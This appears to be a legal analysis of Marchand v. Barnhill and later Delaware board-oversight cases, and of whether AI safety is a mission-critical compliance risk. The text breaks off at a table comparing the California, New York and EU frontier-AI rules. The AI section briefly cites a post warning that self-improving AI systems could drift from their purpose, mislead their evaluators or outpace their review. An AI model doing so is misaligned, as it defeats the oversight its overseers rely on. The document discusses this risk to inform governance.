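# Marchand v. Barnhill and the mission-critical risk standard for AI companies

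## What the Delaware Supreme Court decided about Blue Bell

In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, over a listeria outbreak that had killed three people. The stockholder alleged that the directors had set up no way to stay informed about food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell. Lawyers turned the phrase into a standard that a board must make a real effort to oversee the legal and safety risks on which its company's business depends. Some of them now argue that for companies that build or rely on artificial intelligence (AI), the safety of the AI is such a risk. Others doubt that the standard extends that far, or that a stockholder could win if it did. The 2019 ruling itself was narrower than the phrase "mission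 critical" suggests.

### The duty of oversight

An American company chooses which state to incorporate in, and that state's law governs its directors' duties to the company wherever it does business. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Blue Bell made its ice cream in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama, but its holding company is a Delaware corporation. Suits against directors start in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a chancellor or vice chancellor decides without a jury, and appeals go to the state's Supreme Court.

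Directors owe a Delaware company two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and give matters proper attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than for their own or somebody else's. Most companies' charters spare directors from damages for breaches of care, so a careless director usually pays nothing. The law firm Dechert notes that section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute doesn't allow charters to do the same for disloyalty or bad faith. A stockholder who wants directors to pay for a disaster they failed to notice therefore has to show that they were disloyal, and it is not obvious how inattention could be disloyal.

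Two older decisions connect failures of oversight to the duty of loyalty. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must judge in good faith that the company's reporting system will bring it the information it needs in time. He wrote that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and treated that kind of failure as a breach of loyalty. Lawyers call the board's obligation under these cases the duty of oversight, and a claim that directors breached it a *Caremark* claim.

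Such a claim has two prongs. Under the first, the stockholder alleges that the board made no effort to set up any system of reporting or controls. Under the second, the stockholder alleges that the board had a system but consciously ignored what it showed, including red flags. These are warning signs that reached the directors or that they could not have missed in good faith. Under either prong, the stockholder must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly disregarded their duties. Even gross negligence is not enough. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and Delaware judges have repeated the remark since.

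The stockholder also faces a procedural obstacle. Because the loss falls on the company, he brings a derivative suit, which means he sues on the company's behalf and any recovery goes to the company. But a company's board normally decides whether the company sues. A stockholder must therefore either ask the board to sue or show demand futility, which requires specific facts that give reason to doubt the board could decide the matter fairly. He must do this before discovery, when the other side has to hand over its documents. Jack Marchand, the Blue Bell stockholder, prepared by making a books-and-records request, and the board minutes became the core of his case. Such a request relies on a stockholder's statutory right to inspect certain company papers, which Delaware's legislature has since narrowed.

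### What the managers knew and what the board heard

Strine took his account from Marchand's complaint, the documents behind it and the lower court's opinion. Nobody had yet tested it at a trial.

The Kruse family had run Blue Bell since 1919. Paul Kruse became chief executive in 2004 and chairman of the board in 2014, and Greg Bridges, another family member, was vice president of operations. From 2009 on, inspectors kept finding problems in the plants. In July 2009 the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons in Texas, and Kruse assured the agency that Blue Bell took condensation seriously. When the FDA returned in May 2010, it cited ten violations, including another drip, and noted a spider and its web near the ingredients. State inspectors in Alabama reported dripping ceilings, standing water and open tanks in 2011 and ordered cleaning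 and repairs in 2012 and 2013. In March 2012, inspectors in Oklahoma found that the plant there was failing to guard against contamination.

Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Management received the reports, but the board's minutes from the same period show no discussion of listeria.

| When | What management had | What the board's minutes record |
|---|---|---|
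| January 2014 | Presumptive positive listeria results from the Oklahoma plant on the 20th, and positives again on the 24th | Meeting of the 29th: nothing on listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three counts of coliform bacteria (a sign of poor sanitation) far above legal limits | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from the Texas environmental regulator |
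| September 2014 | Repeated positives from the company's outside laboratory over the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| Mid-February 2015 | Notice from the Texas health department of listeria in Blue Bell samples, then positive swabs from the Texas plant | Meeting of the 19th: nothing on listeria |
| Late February 2015 | A limited recall from the 23rd | Meeting of the 25th: Bridges mentions the recall and says that more information is developing |
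| March 2015 | A suspected link between infections in Kansas and the Texas plant, and a further recall | Meeting of the 25th: a resolution of support for the chief executive, management and employees |

The September remark about the audit was the board's only recorded discussion of food safety before the recalls began. Even after the first recall, the directors did not hold a series of emergency meetings and left the response to management.

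On April 20, 2015, Blue Bell recalled all its products. They had made eight adults ill, five in Kansas and three in Texas, and three of the Kansas patients died. The company shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran short of cash. Moo Partners, a fund controlled by the investor Sid Bass, lent it up to $125 million and bought a $100 million warrant, which gave the fund the right to acquire 42% of the company. That deal reduced the existing owners' share of Blue Bell. A derivative suit addresses losses like these to the company and does not compensate the people who fell ill or the families of those who died.

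### Why the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit

Marchand accused Kruse and Bridges, as managers, of knowingly disregarding the contamination, and he brought a first-prong Caremark claim against the directors. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights dismissed both claims on September 27, 2018.

The claim against the managers failed because Slights thought Marchand had cast doubt on the impartiality of too few directors. Blue Bell's eleven directors held fifteen votes, since Moo Partners had obtained the right to appoint a director with five. Marchand needed to cast doubt on directors with eight votes, and Slights counted seven, which left him one director short, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2019).

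On the Caremark claim, Slights concluded that Blue Bell's food safety measures, taken as a whole, amounted to a system. The company had a sanitation manual and written procedures for consumer complaints, and it used an outside laboratory and an outside auditor. Marchand had not alleged that it lacked any monitoring required by federal or state food law. The board met monthly and heard regularly from Kruse and Bridges about operations. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* adds that these reports sometimes touched on food safety. Slights therefore took Marchand's real complaint to be that the controls had not worked, and Delaware law gives a stockholder no claim for that.

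### Why the Supreme Court reversed

The five justices, sitting together, disagreed with Slights on both points. The count of directors depended on whether one of them, W.J. Rankin, was independent of the Kruse family. Rankin had joined Blue Bell in 1981 as administrative assistant to Paul Kruse's father, rose to chief financial officer, and retired in 2014. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 and put Rankin's name on a building at a local college. Slights had considered him independent because he once voted against Paul Kruse on whether the same person should be chief executive and chairman. Strine replied that voting against someone on a governance question is a much smaller step than suing him. Because the court did not consider Rankin independent, Marchand had the eight directors he needed.

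The Caremark claim needed a different analysis, since here the directors were the defendants and the issue was whether Marchand had pleaded a serious case against them. Strine found six allegations, all drawn from the period before the outbreak engulfed the company, that together supported an inference of bad faith:

1. The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
2. No regular process or protocol required management to keep the board informed about food safety practices, risks or reports.
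3. The board had no schedule, quarterly or twice-yearly for example, for considering key food safety risks.
4. In a key period before the deaths, management received reports that were red flags or at least yellow ones, and the minutes show no sign that the board heard of them.
5. Management gave the board some favorable information about food safety while important reports with a very different picture never reached it.
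6. The record of board meetings contains no suggestion of regular discussion of food safety.

Strine accepted the rule Slights had applied. He wrote that the court was not judging a system's effectiveness after the fact, and he cited earlier cases in which boards escaped liability even though something had gone badly wrong. In *Stone*, a bank paid $50 million in fines after employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. In the General Motors case, people had died. The directors won dismissal in both cases because the plaintiffs could not show that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system. Strine explained that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a protocol for regular reports, or outside monitors it relied on.

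The two courts disagreed about where to look for the system. Slights had counted manuals, audits and inspections anywhere in the company, while Strine counted only what the board had set up to inform itself. He pointed out that routine food regulations are mostly not addressed to boards, so Blue Bell's compliance with some of them showed at best that managers were following standard requirements "in a nominal way", not that directors had arranged to hear when managers failed. The monthly operations reports were not enough either. Strine wrote that "Caremark would be a chimera" if a board could satisfy it just because managers mentioned operations at a board meeting, as they do at any company.

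This makes the first prong easy for a board to satisfy. Strine left the design of the system to the directors' business judgment and asked only that they try. Had Blue Bell's board put food safety on its agenda every quarter and required a summary of test results, Marchand would probably have lost on the first prong, even if the listeria had spread just as far. He might then have had a second-prong claim if the summaries had shown the positive tests and the directors had done nothing. The fifth allegation is a little hard to reconcile with the refusal to judge effectiveness, because a board that hears good news but not bad seems to have a reporting system that works poorly. Strine treated the allegation as evidence that there was no system, since what the board heard depended on what managers chose to mention.

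The court held that Marchand had pleaded enough to go on to discovery and try to prove his claim. It was reviewing a motion to dismiss, where judges must draw every fair inference in the plaintiff's favor from the facts he has pleaded. The court did not find that Blue Bell's directors had broken their duty, and its 2019 ruling did not make any of them liable.

### One phrase

The phrase "mission critical" appears once in the opinion, near the end of the analysis, in a sentence about Blue Bell's food safety. Strine did not define it or say how a court should tell a mission-critical risk from any other. His wording also varied. Elsewhere he wrote of "central compliance risks", a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, and the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue facing the company".

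Still, Strine gave fairly clear reasons for putting food safety in that class. Blue Bell made essentially one product and could thrive only if customers trusted that product to be safe. It also operated under detailed federal and state food law. Because both facts were present, the court didn't need to decide whether either would be enough alone. The opinion doesn't settle what happens when a company faces a grave danger to its customers that no statute covers, or a strict statute on a matter that hardly affects its business. Strine used the word "compliance" in nearly all his formulations, which suggests that he had legal obligations in mind. Later that year, the *Clovis* decision addressed the distinction between those obligations and ordinary business risk.

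Practitioners soon treated "mission-critical" as a general category. By August 2019, the law firm Jones Day had published a client note titled *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The court had used the term for ice cream safety, but other companies could now ask which of their own risks it covered.

### The trial

In August 2019, Blue Bell's board gave control of the case to a special litigation committee, a group of independent directors with power to investigate the claims and decide what the company should do about them. In September 2023, at the committee's request, the court made Blue Bell the plaintiff against its own directors and officers. Control returned to Marchand's side in April 2024. Marchand had died in 2022, and his estate continued the suit.

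The $60 million Blue Bell settlement over the outbreak that some accounts mention was reached in 2020 in a different lawsuit, *Wenske v. Blue Bell Creameries*. The Blue Bell holding company owns about 70% of the partnership that makes the ice cream, and other owners of that partnership sued over the same events. The holding company settled by paying $15 million in cash and canceling $45 million of debt. Nearly five years later, the Marchand defendants noticed that the release in the *Wenske* settlement could be read to cover the claims against them too, and they asked for judgment on that basis.

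In December 2025, Vice Chancellor Cook (2025), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, refused to let the release end the suit before trial. He accepted that the wording gave the defendants "a compelling textual basis", but found it hard not to see their argument as "discomfiting", since they all but conceded that nobody had intended such a release at the time. The power to settle Marchand's claims lay with the special litigation committee, which had taken no part in *Wenske*. No judge had considered whether giving up those claims was fair to the holding company. The defendants had also let the suit run for over five years without mentioning the release. Cook did not finally decide whether the release was valid.

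The trial opened on February 24, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) linked the unusual decision to go to trial to Blue Bell's thin insurance, because insurers had paid to settle similar claims at many other companies. Paul Kruse, who had pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanor over the outbreak and paid a fine, defended the company's practices. He testified that leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). On the third day, the vice president of operations gave much more damaging testimony. He said that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that Kruse had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected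 Testing* (2026). The testing had begun after the US Army, an important customer, complained about coliform bacteria. Cook took an interest in those complaints and pressed the company's leaders on what they had known about the danger and when, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026).

The 2011 episode counts most heavily against Kruse himself. It could help or hurt the other directors. It makes the lack of a reporting line to the board look worse, but a director from whom the chief executive kept bad news can say that he did not know, and bad faith requires knowledge. Strine had cited a 2007 case, *Desimone v. Barrows*, in which the Court of Chancery dismissed a Caremark claim although managers had hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee. Blue Bell, however, had no comparable committee for food safety. The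 estate's burden is also heavier now than Marchand's was in 2019, because it no longer gets the benefit of every fair inference and has to prove what the directors did and their state of mind.

The trial ended with expert testimony in late March. On April 2, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first Caremark trial and a win for the directors "highly probable". It also reported that several days of the directors' testimony had raised concerns for the court about the company's system for reporting red flags, "or lack thereof". The court could state for the first time what evidence proves bad faith at trial, and the lawyer Frank Favia told Bloomberg Law that a decision might also clarify the scope of "mission critical compliance". The law professor Ann Lipton said the court might explain how companies must comply but set the bar for liability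 so high that the standard has "no real bite". Cook had not ruled when the analysis appeared, and there seem to be no reports of a ruling as of early December 2026.

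## How later Delaware cases have applied and limited the standard

Less than four months after the Supreme Court reversed him in the Blue Bell case, Vice Chancellor Slights applied its ruling to Clovis Oncology, a developer of cancer drugs. Unlike Blue Bell, Clovis had no products on the market and no sales. It relied on investors' money, and its prospects depended largely on a lung cancer drug called rociletinib, or Roci. In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Slights (2019) allowed stockholders to sue the whole board over how the company had reported Roci's trial results. As in the Blue Bell case, the court was ruling on untested allegations.

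### Clovis and the unconfirmed responses

Before a drug trial starts, the FDA requires the company to agree on how it will measure success. Clovis chose RECIST, a widely used protocol. Under RECIST, a tumor that shrinks on one scan counts as a response only if a later scan confirms it. Clovis told investors and medical journals that about 60% of patients had responded to Roci. According to a later settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, this figure included unconfirmed responses, and the confirmed rate was 40%.

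The directors could have seen the problem in their own papers. In June 2014, management told them that the rate was 58% and would improve "as patients get to their second and third scans", so the 58% must have included patients who had not yet had a second scan. A later slide marked Roci's rate "*Unconfirmed". Another presentation set Roci's mixed rate of 63% beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso, a rival drug AstraZeneca was racing to bring to market. A December report put the rate by mid-March below 60% and perhaps below 50%. The directors nevertheless signed an annual report in February 2015 that repeated the inflated figures. In July they signed a prospectus that cited 60%, and Clovis raised more than $316 million with it. That November the FDA insisted on confirmed responses, and Clovis announced a rate between 28% and 34%. Its shares fell 70%, which wiped out more than $1 billion, and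 Clovis gave up on Roci the following May.

On the first prong, Slights found it "difficult to conceive" how the stockholders could prove that no reporting system existed. A board committee was expressly responsible for compliance with FDA requirements, and the stockholders conceded that the board reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. But the second-prong claim survived, in part because the same reports showed what the directors had seen. Slights thought it reasonable to infer that a board full of industry experts understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed responses, knew that management was publishing the wrong figure, and did nothing.

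Slights read Strine's opinion to mean that where outside regulation governs a company's mission-critical operations, the board's oversight "must be more rigorously exercised", though Strine had not quite said so. Slights also distinguished compliance with positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, from the business risk inherent in a company's plans. Directors have wide latitude over business risk, because punishing them for bets that fail would discourage them from taking risks, but they may not knowingly break the law. RECIST is close to the line between legal compliance and business risk, because Clovis chose the protocol itself, but once it had agreed on RECIST with the FDA, the agency would not approve a drug whose maker departed from it.

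In *In re Clovis*, Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), whose law firm represented most of Clovis's directors, read the ruling as setting a "somewhat elevated standard" for boards in highly regulated industries. They stressed that directors may still rely in good faith on officers and experts. They also noted that less detailed board minutes would have given the Clovis stockholders less evidence for their claims, but still recommended detailed minutes, which can show what the directors did about bad news.

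Even so, Slights doubted that the stockholders would win easily, and in a footnote he called their case on causation "challenging". Roci may not have worked, in which case nothing the board did could have saved it.

### From single products to Boeing

*Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou* (2020) greatly weakened the argument that the stricter approach applies only to companies that depend on a single product, as Blue Bell and Clovis did. AmerisourceBergen, one of the largest drug distributors in the United States, owned a business that filled syringes with cancer drugs in breach of FDA rules. Although this business was a minor part of the company, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock treated compliance with drug safety law as mission critical and let a second-prong claim proceed.

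The next year, the court considered *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, which arose from two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people. Both times, software that relied on a single sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) went through the failings that Strine had listed at Blue Bell and found remarkably similar allegations against Boeing, though she cautioned that his list was not a checklist for boards.

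None of the board's five committees was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but according to the complaint it never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. Three people present when the board approved the plane in 2011 recalled that no director asked how its larger engines would affect safety. Management's regular reports dealt with production and sales. Employees could raise concerns with an internal safety review board, but it had no reporting link to the directors, and the complaints went no higher than management.

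The board changed little after the first crash. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, waited a week to write to the directors about it, then assured them that the plane was safe. On November 12 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software from airlines and pilots. The directors first met on November 23, on a call that Muilenburg had labeled optional and that has no minutes. In December they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In late February 2019 they formally decided to delay any investigation, and the second plane crashed two weeks later. They set up their first committee on airplane safety that April.

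The claims under both prongs survived. The directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the long certification review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zurn answered, much as Strine had about food inspections, that satisfying a regulator does not show that a board has set up its own way to hear about safety. The second prong normally presupposes a working reporting system, but Zurn reasoned that the directors needed no system to learn of a widely reported crash. She added that if they did have one, as they insisted, they had still ignored a red flag.

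On bad faith, she relied partly on the directors' own words. Director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality and recalled that at another company, he and fellow director David Calhoun had begun every meeting with product safety. Calhoun falsely claimed in public that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash. This seems fairly weak evidence of what the directors knew before October 2018, because Collins was writing after the second crash and Calhoun was defending the board's record in hindsight.

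The stockholders' own lawyer, Joel Friedlander, saw a similar weakness. He told the court it would have been "very difficult" to prove that bad faith by the directors had led to the first crash, but he considered the claim about the months between the crashes stronger (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). The two sides had settled for $237.5 million and governance reforms, as Zurn (2026) recalled in the later case *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Friedlander's side had sought the money from the directors' insurers because no director could have paid that much.

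Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown demand futility for them. In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers also owe a duty of oversight, generally limited to the part of the company they run. A stockholder who sues an officer on the company's behalf must still show demand futility, as in *Boeing*.

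### SolarWinds and business risk

The companies in the cases above had allegedly broken the law, but SolarWinds, which sells IT management software, was the victim of a crime. In 2020, Russian intelligence planted malicious code in its main product to reach its customers, who included nearly all of the Fortune 500 and many US government agencies. Stockholders accused the directors of failing to oversee cybersecurity. In September 2022, in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers but dismissed the suit.

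The stockholders' better argument was that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity from its committees for 26 months. But the board had assigned the subject to two committees, and one had received a briefing in February 2019. Bessette, Biles and Lee (2022) explain in *Chancery Court Decision Illuminates Contours of Director Oversight Liability* that Glasscock refused to infer bad faith from the committees' failure to report to the board when the committees were not a sham. He counted the briefing, which warned of threats in general terms, as an instance of oversight rather than a red flag. A former employee's concerns and a weak password were closer to specific warnings, but the stockholders had not alleged that either reached the board in the relevant period.

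Glasscock also observed that Caremark claims had historically succeeded only where the company violated positive law, and these stockholders alleged no violation. No Delaware case had imposed liability for business risk alone, he wrote, but he could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors acted in such bad faith that they would be liable. He doubted that liability would extend to crimes by outsiders, where the link between the directors' conduct and the harm may be too weak. Where no statute or regulation applies, he considered the effort put into preventing such crimes a business decision for the board. He left undecided whether business risk alone could create liability, because he could dismiss the case for lack of bad faith. SC Media (2023) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in May 2023 for the reasons he had given, so it did not settle the question either.

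Judges defend the distinction by saying they are poorly placed to judge business risks in hindsight. In her 2026 opinion, Zurn drew on a 2009 ruling about Citigroup, in which the court said it was "almost impossible" for a court to tell in hindsight whether directors had evaluated a risk properly. She also quoted a 2023 case: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white."

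### Rulings since 2024

Whether a company is complying can also be unclear. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, agreed in a 2017 consent order with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to change how it advertised credit scores and signed customers up for paid subscriptions. It made some changes immediately and sent the bureau a plan for the rest. Its lawyers advised that it could wait for the bureau's non-objection before carrying out the plan. The bureau never gave one, and later took the position that the order had applied all along. By then the two sides were arguing about the font size of a disclosure, the wording of a disclaimer and the placement of a check box.

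Stockholders argued that TransUnion's directors had knowingly let the company break the law for profit, because the directors had followed the dispute over the order through regular reports. Vice Chancellor Will (2024) dismissed the suit in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, writing that "imperfect compliance is not bad faith", whichever side turned out to be right about the order.

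The Court of Chancery reached a different result in *Brewer v. Turner*, refusing in September 2025 to dismiss a suit over Regions, an Alabama bank. Regions had agreed to pay $191 million to resolve the CFPB's findings about surprise overdraft fees. Its leaders allegedly knew the fees were illegal and kept charging them while they looked for other revenue. The same month, in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, the court let oversight claims go forward over FDA compliance at Teligent, a maker of generic drugs that had gone bankrupt.

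On August 13, 2026, Zurn ruled on Boeing a second time. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, had blown off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The FAA then identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, and the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement that had spared it prosecution over the crashes. But Boeing's board had changed a great deal since 2018.

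| | Around the crash of October 2018 | Around the blowout of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for airplane safety | None | Met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | Often not mentioned | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports from management | Production and sales, with safety mentioned in passing | Regular reports on safety risks, incidents and repairs |
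| Employees' safety complaints | No channel to the board | Regular updates on the reporting program |
| First meeting after the accident | An optional call 25 days later | The safety committee met within a day |

Given this record, the stockholders relied on red flags. They filled 95 pages with reports the board had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts, debris left in aircraft and other problems, and treated nearly every one as a warning the directors had ignored. Zurn thought this would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. In her view, a red flag must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern the kind of misconduct that caused the loss. The shortage of experienced workers was a business risk, and the stockholders had not connected the debris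 to the missing bolts.

The closest issue was probably stamping, where employees certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. The board learned from a 2023 report that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that two years of countermeasures had not yet made much difference. Zurn still viewed it as a risk that management was addressing and that did not require the board to step in. On that reasoning, directors are not liable for continuing violations they hear about year after year, as long as management keeps making a real effort to stop them.

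The stockholders also argued that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet lawfully. They compared the case to *Massey* (2011), in which stockholders accused a coal company's chief executive of knowingly breaking mine safety laws to cut costs. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing, which had repeatedly delayed its targets when problems arose.

### What separates the surviving claims from the dismissed ones

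Every claim that survived a motion to dismiss involved a company accused of breaking the law, and none rested on business risk alone. But a credible accusation was not enough, since TransUnion and Boeing in 2026 also faced them and their directors won. The outcome depended more on what the board's papers showed the directors doing. Claims survived when the papers contained almost nothing about the central risk, as at Blue Bell and at Boeing before 2019, or when they showed that directors were told of a specific violation and recorded no response, as at Clovis. Stockholders lost when the directors had received reports and management was acting on them, even if it acted slowly or without success.

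Showing that a risk is "mission critical" is not enough to win a case. Cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds and airplane safety was mission critical for Boeing in 2024, and both suits failed. The label mostly affects what a judge will infer when a board never discusses a risk. Directors may simply not have thought of a minor matter, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation when they never discuss the one risk that could ruin the company. Once a board has a working committee and a file of regular reports, a judge can no longer infer bad faith from silence, and a stockholder has to point to a particular warning that the directors understood and chose to ignore.

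## Whether AI safety is a mission-critical compliance risk

A stockholder who sued an AI company's directors over safety would probably have to name a law that the company had broken. Until 2026, American law said little about the safety of AI models themselves. Writers disagree about what boards must do. Some compare AI safety to food safety at Blue Bell, while others focus on the older laws that companies now use AI to obey. A skeptic could argue that most AI failures are business risks. New statutes have strengthened the comparison with Blue Bell, but only for the largest developers and mainly for catastrophes.

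### The comparison with food safety

*The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 Stanford Law School post, applies the Blue Bell standard to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system rewrites the mechanisms by which it improves. The post reserves the term for systems whose changes to themselves last, make further changes easier, and happen with little human approval. It excludes agents that check their work and revise their plans, because engineers still control their code and training. A recursively self-improving system could drift from its original purpose, mislead its evaluators, or change faster than they can review it.

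The Stanford Law School post calls the safety and controllability of a system like that "a plausible candidate" for mission-critical treatment if a company's main product depends on it, but acknowledges that "no court has yet so held". *Marchand* involved physical danger in a regulated industry, and Delaware courts have not automatically treated software risks the same way.

Another difference is that Blue Bell sold only ice cream, while Google and Meta sell many things. The post argues that self-improvement is a process behind products, not a product. If ten product lines all run on self-improving systems, one failure could spread to all ten, so the company faces more risk than one with a single line. This seems right, and the AmerisourceBergen ruling had already shown that a company need not depend on one product for the standard to apply.

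The argument about bad faith is weaker. The post argues that a company that leaves out monitoring to save money has made a deliberate choice, which makes bad faith easier to argue. But managers may have made that choice without telling the board, and a claim against directors depends on what the directors knew. The post later accepts this and looks for evidence that somebody warned the directors and that they went ahead anyway.

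The post also suggests that a mid-sized logistics company whose routing software rewrites itself may be "a cleaner test case" than an AI laboratory. This is hard to reconcile with the post's own account of the law. California's AI safety statute doesn't apply to such a company, so a stockholder couldn't allege that the company violated it. A leading AI developer is much more like Blue Bell, because it needs customers to trust its models and now has statutory duties concerning their dangers.

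### Companies that use AI to obey the law

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, is more concerned with companies that use AI than with those that build it. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in March 2026, he argues that AI becomes mission-critical when a company relies on it to meet legal or safety obligations. Banks, for example, use machine learning to detect money laundering, and the law requires them to report suspicious transactions. If a bank's model stops flagging those transactions, the bank can break the law without anyone there deciding to. Employees failed to file the reports in *Stone v. Ritter*, but at a bank today the failure could begin in the software.

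This argument requires no new law about AI, because money laundering law already supplies the duty. It doesn't require a lower bar for liability either. Matera thinks AI changes only the evidence by which directors show good faith, not the legal standard. Directors don't have to understand how a model works inside, and some errors are inevitable. But Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, advises boards to learn where AI sits in the company's controls, make a manager responsible for it, and review its performance periodically. Directors may rely on experts and vendors in good faith, but not blindly.

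The second prong, which concerns red flags, is harder to apply when software decides which transactions a person will look at. The software's mistakes also hide the warnings, and a board "cannot consciously disregard a warning that never materializes". Matera would therefore treat signs that the monitoring itself is failing as red flags. If a bank's alerts fell sharply while regulators kept asking about suspicious accounts, directors who knew both facts and did nothing could face a second-prong claim. He cites *Stone* as a case about ignoring repeated violations, but the directors in *Stone* won, so it is a poor precedent for liability. His idea still fits the second prong well if stockholders can show that the directors knew about the mismatch.

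Harvard's ethics center goes further than this. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* lists four contexts in which harm from AI could support a Caremark claim:

- AI is the essence of the company's business.
- AI is a central component of its core operations.
- AI supports its operations in a high-risk area.
- The company uses AI routinely, and foreseeable harm results.

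The list covers an AI developer and Matera's bank, but it would also cover a shop whose chatbot misleads customers. A routine use of AI seems unlikely to be mission-critical, because its failure would rarely threaten the company's ability to do business.

The Safra Center also thinks a risk can be mission-critical even where no binding law covers it, if the company is extraordinarily dependent on the thing at risk, the risk is widespread, and voluntary rules call for action. It bases this on SolarWinds, where the judge called cybersecurity mission-critical without relying on a statute, though the stockholders lost. The Center suggests AI could be the "extreme hypothetical" the judge mentioned, in which directors might be liable for business risk alone. But the judge was describing extreme bad faith by directors, and an extremely dangerous technology would not be enough by itself.

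### The case for treating it as business risk

The skeptical position rests more on Delaware court decisions than on writing about AI. Food inspectors visited Blue Bell's plants, the FDA had to approve Clovis's drug, and the FAA certified Boeing's planes. Matera himself observes that the courts stressed mission-critical risks "particularly in highly regulated industries". The SolarWinds stockholders, who alleged no violation of law, lost. On this view, a model that gives dangerous answers is a business problem if no law forbids them, like a model that gives wrong answers or costs more to run than it earns. Directors would decide how much to spend on making it safer, as they do with its speed.

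A good reason to limit directors' oversight liability to legal compliance is that a statute tells them in advance what the company has to do. Without one, a judge would have to decide in hindsight how much testing was enough. But directors would then be least accountable in new industries where legislation lags, however dangerous their products.

The Stanford Law School post advises company lawyers to present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a compliance and safety obligation rather than a business risk. That could change what the directors discuss and what the minutes record. But a lawyer's description doesn't create a legal obligation, so the dispute depends largely on what laws legislators have passed.

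### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

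A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must comply with that framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

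Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's statute, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the bill text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement deals with the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and a developer can file it without showing that its model is safe.

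The European Union's AI Act covers more models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act regulates some general-purpose models based on their capabilities, regardless of their intended use. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

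| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
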